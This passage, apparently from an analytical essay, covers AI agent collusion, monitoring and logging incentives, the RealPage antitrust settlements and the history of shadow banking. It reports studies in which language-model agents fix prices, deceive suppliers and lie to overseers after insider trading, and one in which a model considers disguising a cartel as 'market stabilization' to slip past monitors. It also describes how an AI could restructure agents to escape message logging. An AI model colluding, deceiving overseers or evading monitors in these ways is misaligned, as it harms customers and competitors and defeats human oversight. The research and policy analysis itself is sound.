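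The 200 could still react indirectly. An agent outside the system might check its deals less carefully once the plants it depends on have become more reliable. That would reduce the gain from the stricter rule, but the gain would disappear only if the loss on each outside exchange rose by 80 cents.

### Does telling agents about monitoring change what they do?

All of this assumes the mover responds to incentives. *Position: Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests that assumption in a simple market. Two copies of a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, run competing firms. In each round, each copy sees past prices and its own sales, then sets a new price. The copies cannot send messages.

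Each unit costs a firm $1 to make. At a price of about $1.47, neither firm could earn more by changing its price alone, which is the competitive outcome. At about $1.93, the two firms together earn as much as possible. The researchers measure collusion by where profits fall between these points:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is a firm's average profit, π_N its profit under competition and π_M its profit when both firms charge the monopoly price. Agents told only to maximise profit earned 27.36 per round, against 22.30 under competition and 33.75 at the monopoly price. That gives a Δ of 0.44, so they captured 44 per cent of the possible gain from colluding. They started near the competitive price and raised their prices over 300 rounds.

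The researchers then changed the instructions, repeating each version 20 times:

| What the agents faced | Average price | Δ, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| The same, plus notice that the government monitors behaviour | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| The same, plus notice that it monitors thoughts | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| The same, plus notice that it monitors both | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
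| Maximise profit but avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with fines from an AI "warden" | $1.64 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |

The paper calls the effect of monitoring marginal. Δ was 0.16 lower, a drop of more than a third, when agents were told that the government watched their behaviour, but results varied so much between runs that the experiment can't show whether the notice worked. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference ranges from a slight increase in collusion to a drop of nearly 0.4.

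In one contrary result, a notice that thoughts were monitored nearly doubled Δ, from 0.32 to 0.62, when the researchers also hinted that cooperation would be beneficial. But this was one of nine combinations of notice and instruction they tried, so it isn't strong evidence that such notices backfire.

The notices also told agents that the government was watching for collusion, but not what would happen if it found any, and deterrence depends on both. In the condition above, they raised p without specifying F.

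The test with fines has a similar weakness. The researchers told the warden, another copy of the model, to keep prices low but to fine the firms as little as possible. Its fines came to about 4 per cent of profits, roughly a quarter of what the two firms gained over competitive pricing, so a firm that paid them and kept colluding still earned more than it would have by competing. With three firms, average collusion was higher with the warden than without it, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

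The bottom rows of the table can also mislead. Agents told to avoid collusion had a lower Δ, but they charged customers more. Their Δ fell because the small model had become worse at making money.

OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 model followed the same instruction. Its Δ was 0.20 when the model was told only to maximise profit and 0.00 when it was also told to avoid collusion, with prices almost exactly at the competitive level. This weakens the paper's broader suggestion that reasoning agents collude whatever their instructions. It doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would respond to monitoring, because the researchers tested the monitoring notices only on the small model.

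In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers altered the small model's internal activity to push it towards competition or collusion, which moved Δ from 0.01 to 0.78. An AI judge that read the agents' written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout, and six other judge models did no better at tracking the change. At least for a model altered in this way, reading more of the reasoning does not raise an overseer's chance of detection, p.

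### Do agents respond to penalties that hurt?

Larger penalties had a much clearer effect in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Its agents ran two firms that each chose how much of two products to make, a set-up that economists call a Cournot market. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in a different product. Again, the agents could not message each other.

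The researchers compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. The agents had no rules against collusion in the first, and a written ban in their instructions in the second. In the third, they faced a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it between them. A firm could go from active to warned, fined and suspended, and could work its way back by competing again.

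A simple program, not a language model, checked quantities and market shares for signs of collusion. Fines started at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rose to 100 per cent, with a minimum of $200. Every round, each agent received a notice of its status, the penalties it faced and how to recover.

The researchers graded each run by how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded the competitive level. Half of the runs without rules reached the most severe grade. With the written ban, 44 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. With enforcement, 5.6 per cent did.

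Severe collusion became rare with enforcement, but the agents didn't obey the rules from the start. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and it took action at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. The agents seem to have adjusted after penalties began, on average around the fifth round.

The written ban lowered average collusion for a pair of Grok-4 Fast agents but raised it for a pair of GPT-5 Mini agents. Enforcement lowered average collusion for all three models and for every mixed pair.

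This is the best evidence of the three that agents respond to incentives, but it has gaps. The enforced regime added both fines and notices with advice on recovery, and the main comparison doesn't separate them, so some of the improvement might come from telling agents exactly what to change. The program also monitored much the same measures that the researchers used to grade the runs, so agents that learned to stay just under its thresholds would appear to have improved. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

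Their own condition for deterrence is

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in $100 a round and the program catches it half the time, the sanction has to cost at least $200. The condition has no term for the cost of moving or for the value of an official channel, and the experiment didn't need one. The agents' only channel was the market itself, which the program watched. They could stop colluding or pay, but they couldn't take their coordination elsewhere.

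### Price-fixing by email

In another set of simulations, agents could talk, and some openly proposed illegal deals. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a July 2026 run in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed and could email each other under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol cut its own price to $2.14. By giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin, Sol could undercut everyone who kept the deal.

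Sol's rivals had little recourse because, although agents in the simulation could report problems to management, every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An official is unlikely to protect a price-fixing deal anyway. This lack of protection makes collusion fragile, and it is one reason V can keep honest coordination in an official channel but does little to keep a cartel there.

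Before Sol proposed common prices, Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited three rivals into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. Futurism reports that the price of water did rise to $3 and that the model congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination".

The agents had no reason to hide, so their openness doesn't show that they don't care who is watching. Their score depended only on money, and management never stepped in, so the expected penalty was close to zero. Under the condition above, an agent in that position should stay where it is, because moving takes effort and there is almost no penalty to avoid. The openness is equally consistent with an agent that reasoned this way and one that never considered its audience.

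Claude Fable 5 showed more signs of thinking about detection. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in five competitive runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

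In one run, Fable 5 first described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". This would have disguised the message while keeping it in the same channel. An overseer who watches only for agents leaving the audited channel would miss it.

Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easily an act can be detected than on how much harm it does. If so, the model would be responding to something like p. But training may have taught it to refuse fraud more firmly than price-fixing, and the model often reasoned that nobody in a simulation could get hurt.

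The tendency to collude also varies between models. In four competitive games in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, although all three deceived their suppliers (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). An operator who set penalties based on one model's behavior might find that the next model needs no penalties for price-fixing but does need them for something else.

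## Why might operators prefer that their agents' coordination go unrecorded?

An operator pays fines and wages, so it can weigh costs even if its agents can't. It decides where the agents may write to each other and whether anyone keeps a copy of the messages. It might prefer that no one does because review is expensive, because the messages contain other people's secrets, because a log could end up in court, or because the agents' coordination makes money in a way that would be illegal for people.

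### Paying for the reader

Storing messages costs much less than reading them. The purchasing firm's compliance officer can read 960 of the agents' 8,000 daily messages, so the firm would need nine officers to read everything. An operator that wants to save money will probably cut the reading first and keep the log.

Competition adds to the pressure. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that people can't effectively oversee AI that works at machine speed, and that firms in competitive markets gain an advantage by removing people from the process. A firm that holds each order for ten minutes may lose the steel to a rival that doesn't.

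A firm in that position might refuse to be the only one to adopt review but accept a rule that also binds the rival. It could also have the officer review a random sample of messages after they are sent, so that no order is delayed. The officer would find some problems too late to prevent them, but the agents would have no delay to avoid.

### Other people's secrets

A log copies whatever the agents handle, which might include a supplier's confidential discount or a driver's phone number. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A firm's lawyers could reasonably object to keeping every message for years.

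That is a reason to keep a smaller log for a limited time. The firm can remove names before storage, restrict who opens the file and delete old entries. But a firm that deleted its logs after 30 days could not trace a longer-running case back to its start. At OpenAI, the note about the protein file was 68 days old when a monitoring tool raised the alert that led the company to its agents.

Operators can also use confidentiality as an excuse. A regulator could test this by proposing a log that protects confidential information, perhaps with names removed and an outside auditor holding it. An operator that still refuses probably has another reason for not wanting a record.

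### A log is also evidence

Antitrust cases often depend on what firms wrote down. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its settlement with the rent-software company RealPage, cites a phrase about a rising tide lifting all ships. The department alleged that RealPage and its landlord customers used the phrase to explain how the software would move their prices. Anyone injured by an antitrust violation in the United States can also sue for three times the damage, so such a phrase can cost a firm a lot of money.

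Operators also worry that they may not know what their agents have written. A firm has to decide whether to keep a log before it knows whether the log would help clear the firm or convict it.

Courts can punish a firm for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but a firm that never made a record has usually done nothing wrong unless a rule required one. An operator worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to switch logging off early, before it has anything in particular to hide.

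Without rules to prevent it, an operator that keeps good records bears a risk that a careless competitor avoids. A duty to record would remove the choice not to keep records. Regulators could also reduce penalties for operators that find and report problems from their own logs, or presume the worst when an operator can't show what its agents wrote.

### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for ordinary apartment buildings. Landlords who used its main products gave it access to confidential data such as signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage trained its models on the pooled data, and the software also used competitors' data when it recommended a rent. Each landlord signed its own contract with RealPage, so competitors could influence one another's rents without speaking.

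The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and added six property managers as defendants the following January. Their main claims rest on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. They alleged that landlords agreed to share sensitive information for use in each other's pricing, and that each landlord also agreed with RealPage to use the software as designed, which tended to align rents.

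The second claim matters most for agents because it doesn't depend on a promise between two landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), on its settlement with the property manager Pinnacle, describes the agreement as landlords adopting and using software that they understood would likely align their pricing. Rival firms that all hired purchasing agents from one vendor could face a similar claim if the vendor pooled their confidential bids.

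Some features also favored higher rents, according to the complaint. The software would not recommend a rent below a floor that depended on competitors, but it could exceed the matching ceiling. With a floor of $1,800 and a ceiling of $2,200, it might recommend $2,250 but never $1,750.

RealPage denies wrongdoing and says its nonpublic data were aggregated and anonymised. Anonymising hides which people and buildings the data came from, but a model can still use the data to move many landlords' rents together.

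The RealPage case is better evidence that firms can profit from coordination that looks like ordinary software use than that they want to avoid leaving a record. Software that pulls lease data every day leaves a much fuller record than a phone call does. The landlords also kept talking. The Justice Department alleged that competitors discussed pricing strategies at RealPage's user meetings, and that RealPage and landlords gathered rivals' data through calls and emails.

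### What the settlement requires

The federal settlement restricts what goes into the software and how the software behaves:

| Part of the service | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Use only the owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training its models | Use nonpublic data only if they are at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Local patterns | Look for no geographic effects narrower than a state in its current models, or than the whole country in new ones |
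| Limits on price changes | Let rents fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling, with the landlord setting that percentage |
| Automatic acceptance of recommendations | Let each landlord configure it individually |
| Surveys and meetings | Conduct no new market surveys, and hold no discussions of pricing strategy or of trends based on nonpublic data |

The exceptions are fairly detailed. For example, if a building has less than two years of history and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may borrow data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area.

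A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the department can extend that period by up to 18 months. The department can also inspect the company's code and interview its staff. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, Newsday reported.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's deal with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). That October, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a separate case brought by renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The court has not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). Several states are still pursuing their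 own claims and have rejected RealPage's argument that the federal deal made those claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

In *Closing Costs*, a critique for the American Antitrust Institute, Fisher (2026) supports the settlement's aims but doubts that its terms will achieve them. The terms still allow landlords' software to read every competitor's advertised rent, so the programs could learn to raise rents together without any confidential data.

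### Rules that apply whatever the channel

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software in every industry. It bans using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing someone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. The law's definition of a shared algorithm covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, confidential or not. But the first ban requires an agreement, so it may not cover programs that merely learn to follow each other's public prices.

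New York's law is narrower but stricter. It prohibits residential landlords from using pricing algorithms to set rents, and Multifamily Dive describes it as the first statewide ban of its kind. It took effect in December 2025, after RealPage had sued to block it. RealPage argues that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025).

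New York's attorney general asked the court to dismiss RealPage's suit in January 2026. *RealPage Flags Justices' Therapy Ruling In NY Law Challenge* (Dixon, 2026) reports that the case was still open in April, when RealPage pointed the court to a new Supreme Court ruling against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy. If price recommendations count as protected speech, other states may find it harder to ban the software that makes them outright.

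A ban on one kind of software could also lead landlords to coordinate by telephone again. The Justice Department's later settlements with landlords address this possibility. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the property manager Willow Bridge bars the company from using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents, whatever the source, including text messages, spreadsheets, shared documents and online forums. It also bars Willow Bridge from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular pricing product.

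A better message system won't stop an operator that profits from collusion from leaving the audited channel. A rule like Willow Bridge's at least removes the legal advantage of switching channels, since the company breaks the rule wherever it got the data, but someone still has to discover the violation.

### Letting AI look for the gap

An AI might find a lightly regulated channel for its operator. In a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Danielsson and Uthemann call AI "very good at searching for regulatory arbitrage". A bank could ask for the cheapest way to make an investment, and the AI might find one with the same risks but a lower capital requirement.

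Their example is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposure. A bank might use derivatives, contracts whose value follows that of another asset, to take on much the same risk as buying the asset while adding less to its measured exposure. The bank would still give its supervisor every number the rules require.

The same could happen with a rule on agents. Suppose a regulator requires the purchasing firm to log all messages between agents. Even if nobody asked for secrecy, an AI system that the firm had asked to cut compliance costs might propose replacing the 40 agents with one agent that has 40 sets of tools and a shared memory. The plants would coordinate as before, but there would be no messages between agents to log.

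Danielsson and Uthemann don't document a case in which AI found such a gap for a bank. The leverage example is hypothetical, and their main experimental evidence shows a model breaking a rule and hiding it, which isn't arbitrage. In that experiment, by Scheurer and colleagues, a language model had instructions to obey securities law and make a profit. It received private information, traded on it illegally, and then lied to its overseers.

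The argument is still plausible, because software is well suited to searching through many permitted structures for the cheapest. Better evidence would be a fall in banks' capital requirements after they adopted AI, with no change in their actual risks.

They also argue that rewards and punishments don't work on AI as they do on people. That seems too strong for agents that can read about a penalty and adjust, as agents did in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market. Even if they are right, the bank still cares about fines, so a supervisor can penalise it for using the structure its AI found.

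### When staff choose the tool

An employee, rather than the firm, may take coordination off the record. Suppose a buyer at plant 12 finds the approved agent slow and connects a personal AI account to the shared document. The firm has paid for a logged system and wants it used, but part of its purchasing now runs through an account it can't inspect. The buyer would probably switch back if the approved tool were faster.

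Unapproved AI use matters most here when it creates a channel between agents, as when an employee lets a personal agent negotiate with other plants. Asking a chatbot to reword an email doesn't create one. A survey that asked only whether staff had used an unapproved AI tool would count both, so it would be a poor measure of how much agent coordination firms are missing. Researchers would also need to ask whether the tool could act on the employee's behalf and whether it exchanged information with other agents.

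### Why many operators want the record

A log of most everyday coordination is useful to the operator. If plant 12 says it was promised 200 tonnes of steel and plant 7 denies it, the firm can look up the message. If an agent orders 2,000 tonnes instead of 200, engineers can trace whether the mistake came from a person, a tool or another agent. An insurer that covers the loss will also want to know this, and could make logging a condition of the policy.

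Being open to inspection can also have commercial value. RealPage's lawyer said the federal settlement gave the company and its customers "certainty and finality", and welcomed the department's willingness to approve its product changes. Under a separate settlement, the landlord Willow Bridge can use RealPage's products without a compliance certificate once the court has entered RealPage's judgment, but it needs a certificate from any other outside vendor. A customer that wants to avoid paperwork therefore has a reason to choose RealPage, the company under supervision.

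RealPage accepted those terms to end a lawsuit, so its case doesn't show that operators would invite a monitor on their own. But it does show that scrutiny can bring business as well as drawbacks. That business would add to V, the value of staying in the official channel, in the migration condition from the previous section.

The same operator may want a record of one conversation and not of another. The purchasing firm gains from logging what its agents promise each other, but it might not want a log of what they say to a competitor's agents. Asking operators whether they keep logs would miss this, because a firm could truthfully say yes while leaving its most sensitive channel unlogged.

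### Who is liable when nobody gave the order?

Suppose an AI purchasing agent, without instructions, starts agreeing on bids with a competitor's agents in a shared document. The law on such cases is unsettled, but firms have long been held liable for employees who ignored instructions. In 1972, a US appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels after a human purchasing agent at one of its hotels threatened to stop buying from a supplier as part of a boycott, even though his managers had told him not to take part. An AI agent isn't an employee, so courts would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies.

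Danielsson and Uthemann point out that it may be difficult or impossible to say whether responsibility lies with the firm that used the AI, its executives, the vendor or the developer. They warn that unclear responsibility can reward opacity. A firm that expects investigators to struggle to assign blame has little reason to keep a record that would help them.

A firm's decision to log also depends on what the law requires a plaintiff to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents' deal will create $2 million in liability for the firm if it runs for a year, but $200,000 if the firm finds and stops it early. Logging and review cost $400,000.

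If the firm is liable only for deals it knew about, not looking is cheapest, because the firm saves the $400,000 and can truthfully say it didn't know. If the firm is liable regardless of what it knew, the cheaper choice depends on how likely an outsider is to discover the deal. At 40 per cent, the firm expects to lose $800,000 without a log and $600,000 with one, so logging is cheaper. Below 30 per cent, not looking is cheaper again. Strict liability therefore encourages logging only if an outsider has a fair chance of discovering the deal.

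The landlord settlements combine both elements. Willow Bridge may not use competitors' data, whether the data reach it "directly or through an intermediary". Read literally, that would include data an AI agent picked up in a shared document without anyone's knowledge, though no court has had to decide this. At Pinnacle, the employees who manage rents must swear under penalty of perjury that they haven't disclosed, solicited or used such data. If Pinnacle gave that work to AI agents, a person would still have to sign, and it would be unwise to sign without a record of what the agents had written.

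## How did shadow banking grow up around bank rules?

Bank rules helped shadow banking grow. In the 1970s, savers escaped a cap on interest. Before the 2008 crisis, banks put loans into separate companies. Less regulated lenders also took over some of the lending that tighter capital rules made costly for banks.

### Savers leave the banks

In 1933, Congress banned US banks from paying interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the rate on savings accounts, which it did in a rule called Regulation Q. Lawmakers feared that banks would compete for deposits by offering high rates and then make risky loans to cover the interest.

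For much of the next three decades, the caps were above what banks would have paid anyway, so they cost savers little. Then inflation pushed up market rates. Some savers withdrew their money and bought Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt. In 1970, the Treasury raised the smallest bill it sold from $1,000 to $10,000, partly to keep small savers in the banks.

That stopped small savers from buying bills on their own and made money market funds more useful to them. A money market fund pools many people's savings and buys short-term debt from governments, banks and companies, so ten people with $1,000 each could now buy a bill together. Regulation Q didn't apply because the savers owned shares in the fund rather than deposits, and the fund paid them dividends rather than interest.

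Money market funds grew when market interest rates rose well above the cap on what banks could pay savers. In 1977, Treasury bills paid about 5.3 per cent and banks could pay 5 per cent on savings. The funds held less than $4 billion that year. At times in 1981, bills paid more than 15 per cent, while the cap was 5.25 per cent. A saver with $5,000 would have earned about $260 a year at the bank and could have earned more than $700 in a fund. By the end of 1982, the funds held about $220 billion.

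In the migration condition from earlier, the cost of complying had risen to almost ten percentage points of interest. Moving was legal, so there was no penalty. Savers who moved mainly gave up deposit insurance, and many decided it was worth less than the extra interest.

Regulation Q no longer capped the rate on deposits of $100,000 or more, so money market funds could buy large certificates of deposit from the banks that savers had left. The banks got some of the money back this way, but they paid the market rate for it, which was higher than the capped rate they had paid savers.

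Congress let banks offer a competing account at market rates from December 1982, and the funds shrank by about $40 billion in 1983. A better official channel drew users back, as it might in the purchasing firm. But the funds soon began growing again and held more than $3 trillion by 2008. Regulation Q explains their early growth better than their later growth, because the caps on savings accounts were gone by 1986. By then, savers were familiar with the funds, and companies had found them a convenient place to keep cash.

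### How a bank moved loans off its books

Money market funds need safe short-term debt to buy. By 2007, conduits had become one of their biggest suppliers. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, describe how these worked:

1. A bank sets up the conduit as a separate legal entity.
2. The conduit buys loans or securities that typically take three to five years to repay. They may come from the bank itself, its customers or other banks.
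3. The conduit pays for them by selling commercial paper, a kind of IOU, mostly due within 30 days.
4. When the IOUs fall due, the conduit sells new ones and uses the money to repay the old ones.
5. The bank guarantees that investors will get their money even if nobody buys the new IOUs.

Like a bank, the conduit therefore borrowed for a month to lend for years. In July 2007, conduits had $1.3 trillion of this paper outstanding, compared with $940 billion of Treasury bills.

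Banks preferred to do this through a conduit because of capital rules. Capital is money from a bank's shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The rules of the time required about $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary corporate loans. A bank that truly sold the loans no longer carried their risk, so it no longer needed capital for them. But the guarantee could return the risk to the bank, and the amount of capital the bank then needed depended on the type of guarantee.

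| Guarantee | When the bank had to repay investors | Share of conduit paper, January 2007 | Share in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Whatever happened to the loans | 13% | None |
| Liquidity | Unless the loans were formally in default | 61% | None |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the vehicle also issued longer-term debt with no guarantee | 7% | 16.6% |

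US regulators treated a credit guarantee like a loan on the bank's own books and required the bank to hold full capital against it. They assumed that a liquidity guarantee covered only a temporary shortage of buyers, not bad loans, and before 2004 they required no capital for it.

Banks defined default in their liquidity guarantees in a way that made the guarantees cover bad loans too. A typical contract counted the loans as in default only once a slow-moving measure, such as the share of late payments, passed a set level. The commercial paper had a median of 28 days left to run, so if the loans started to go bad, investors could refuse to buy new paper and have the bank repay them before the loans officially defaulted.

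### What the bank saved

US regulators changed the capital charge for liquidity guarantees in 2004, to a tenth of the charge for loans on the bank's books. Suppose a bank had $1 billion of corporate loans:

- On its own books, it needed $1 billion × 8% = $80 million of capital.
- In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, it needed $1 billion × 10% × 8% = $8 million.

The conduit freed $72 million for other uses. Acharya and colleagues assume that capital costs a bank about five percentage points a year more than short-term debt. At that rate, the required capital would cost an extra $4 million a year with the assets on the bank's books, but only $400,000 with the assets in the conduit.

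Two banks that reported their conduit income separately earned about 0.1 per cent of the sums they had committed, or $1 million a year on $1 billion. At that rate, the bank would make $600,000 a year under the lighter capital charge and lose $3 million under the full one. These figures leave out running costs and the small credit guarantees that many conduits had, but the gap is large enough that most conduits probably wouldn't have existed under the full charge.

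Conduit paper also stalled and then grew as the rules changed. The energy company Enron had hidden debt in similar vehicles, and after it collapsed in 2001, US accounting officials began working on a rule to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets. The total amount of paper stayed flat for about three years. In July 2004, bank regulators decided to leave conduit loans out of the main capital calculation even if accountants counted them. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then grew from $500 billion that September to $900 billion in July 2007. The new 10 per cent charge was higher than the old charge of zero, but banks no longer faced the much heavier requirement that would have applied if conduit loans had been included in that calculation.

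Banks also had to meet a leverage ratio based on total assets. They got around it by selling outsiders notes that would absorb a conduit's expected losses. Because defaults had been rare, these notes came to only about 0.1 per cent of a conduit's assets. Once a bank had sold them, accountants took the conduit off its balance sheet, even though the bank kept nearly all the risk of a serious loss.

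### The ratio that supervisors watched stayed healthy

If banks used conduits to save capital, the banks shortest of capital should have used them most. Acharya and colleagues tested this on 126 large US and European banks from 2000 to 2006, measuring capital both by the official ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets and by the ratio of equity to total assets.

Banks with less equity relative to their total assets used more liquidity-guaranteed paper. Conduit paper averaged 25 per cent of a bank's equity, and the figure was about 10 percentage points lower for a bank whose equity ratio was 2.6 percentage points higher. There was no such link for paper with credit guarantees, which offered investors much the same protection but saved the bank no capital. This difference is the strongest evidence that capital rules were the motive, because a bank that just wanted to invest more could have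 used either kind.

The official capital ratio had no clear relationship with conduit use. The researchers expected this, since a bank short of capital could use conduits to keep its official ratio up. The purchasing firm would have the same problem if it judged its agents by counting unsigned orders above $50,000, because agents that had learned to split their orders would do well on that measure.

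### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium that conduits paid on overnight paper over the rate banks charged each other rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many investors stopped buying, and the amount of paper outstanding fell to $833 billion by December.

Most investors were repaid in full. About 97.5 per cent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 avoided default, including all the paper with credit or liquidity guarantees. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the conduits' assets lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, of which outside investors bore only $1.8 billion to $5.2 billion. These loss estimates are rough because nobody published the conduits' actual losses, so the researchers had to assume loss rates of 5 to 15 per cent.

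Full capital charges would have required the 30 largest sponsors to hold about $69 billion more capital, only 6 per cent above what they already had. But some banks had taken on far more risk relative to their capital. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had sponsored $12.5 billion of paper with $1.3 billion of capital. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a rescue on 17 August, eight days after the run began.

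Full capital charges wouldn't have covered every loss either, since the charge was 8 per cent and the worse estimate put losses at 15 per cent. They would have helped mainly by making conduits unprofitable. Acharya and colleagues note that banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators required full capital, sponsored no conduits.

Conduit paper appealed to investors who needed a safe place to keep large sums for a short time. In 2007, US deposit insurance covered only $100,000 per depositor at each bank, so a company that wanted to keep $50 million safe for a month could not rely on a bank account. It could instead put the money in a money market fund, which could buy conduit paper with a bank's guarantee. Without this demand for safe short-term debt, conduits would have struggled to grow so large. Capital rules help explain why banks met the demand with liquidity guarantees, but not why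 the demand existed.

In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held some of its debt, could no longer repay investors a full dollar per share. Investors rushed to withdraw from other money market funds too, and the Treasury temporarily guaranteed the funds that signed up. The government thus extended a form of insurance to money that savers had moved out of insured deposits to earn higher returns.

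### A measured leak in London

British regulation between 1998 and 2007 made it possible to measure how much of a bank rule's effect remains when others can step in. Conduits show only how a bank can get around a rule.

The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, ranging from 8 to 23 per cent, and changed it over time. It based these minimums more on how a bank was organised and run than on how its loans were performing. If it had raised them whenever loans went bad, it would be hard to tell whether the higher requirements or the bad loans had reduced lending.

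Branches of foreign banks lent in the same market but followed their home countries' capital rules, typically a flat 8 per cent minimum. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, compared these branches with the regulated banks. When a regulated bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points. For each 1 per cent that the rule reduced regulated banks' lending, foreign branches that lent to the same industries increased their lending by about 3 per cent.

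That doesn't mean the branches more than made up the difference, because they were much smaller. The average branch lent £630 million, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, although there were 173 branches and only 104 regulated banks. The leakage was therefore

3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

So the rule still had about two thirds of its effect on the two groups' combined lending. The 3.0 figure ranges from about 2.7 to 3.3 across the paper's versions of the calculation, which would put leakage between 30 and 36 per cent. The statistical uncertainty around each version is wider than this range.

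The true leakage may have been higher, because the calculation leaves out companies that borrowed from banks abroad or sold bonds. Aiyar and colleagues think these were less important, because a lender needs local knowledge to set the terms of a loan and watch the borrower. In early results from related work, they found that foreign banks with both a regulated UK subsidiary and an unregulated UK branch moved loans from one to the other, and that this shift was larger than the one between unrelated lenders. It is easier to move business between two parts of the same company.

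Regulated banks, by contrast, didn't noticeably take over one another's business. Their requirements averaged 11 per cent, so the branches, at 8 per cent, could take the business more cheaply.

### Regulation, technology and US mortgages

After the crisis, the same question came up in the much larger market for US home loans. The share of new mortgages made by lenders that take no deposits grew from about 30 per cent in 2007 to 50 per cent in 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) asked how much of this growth came from rules on banks.

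Researchers compared counties where banks were more or less exposed to four new burdens, including higher capital requirements, lawsuits over old mortgages and the closure of a lenient regulator. If regulation was pushing business out of banks, nonbanks should have gained most where the local banks were most exposed. They did, and the timing matched the rule changes, but nonbanks only partly filled the gaps that banks left.

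Technology was the other main possible cause of nonbanks' growth. By 2015, lenders that worked mostly online made about a quarter of all nonbank mortgages. They charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, and borrowers seem to have been paying for a faster and easier application. Using a model of how borrowers choose among lenders, the researchers attribute about 60 per cent of nonbanks' growth to regulation and 30 per cent to online technology.

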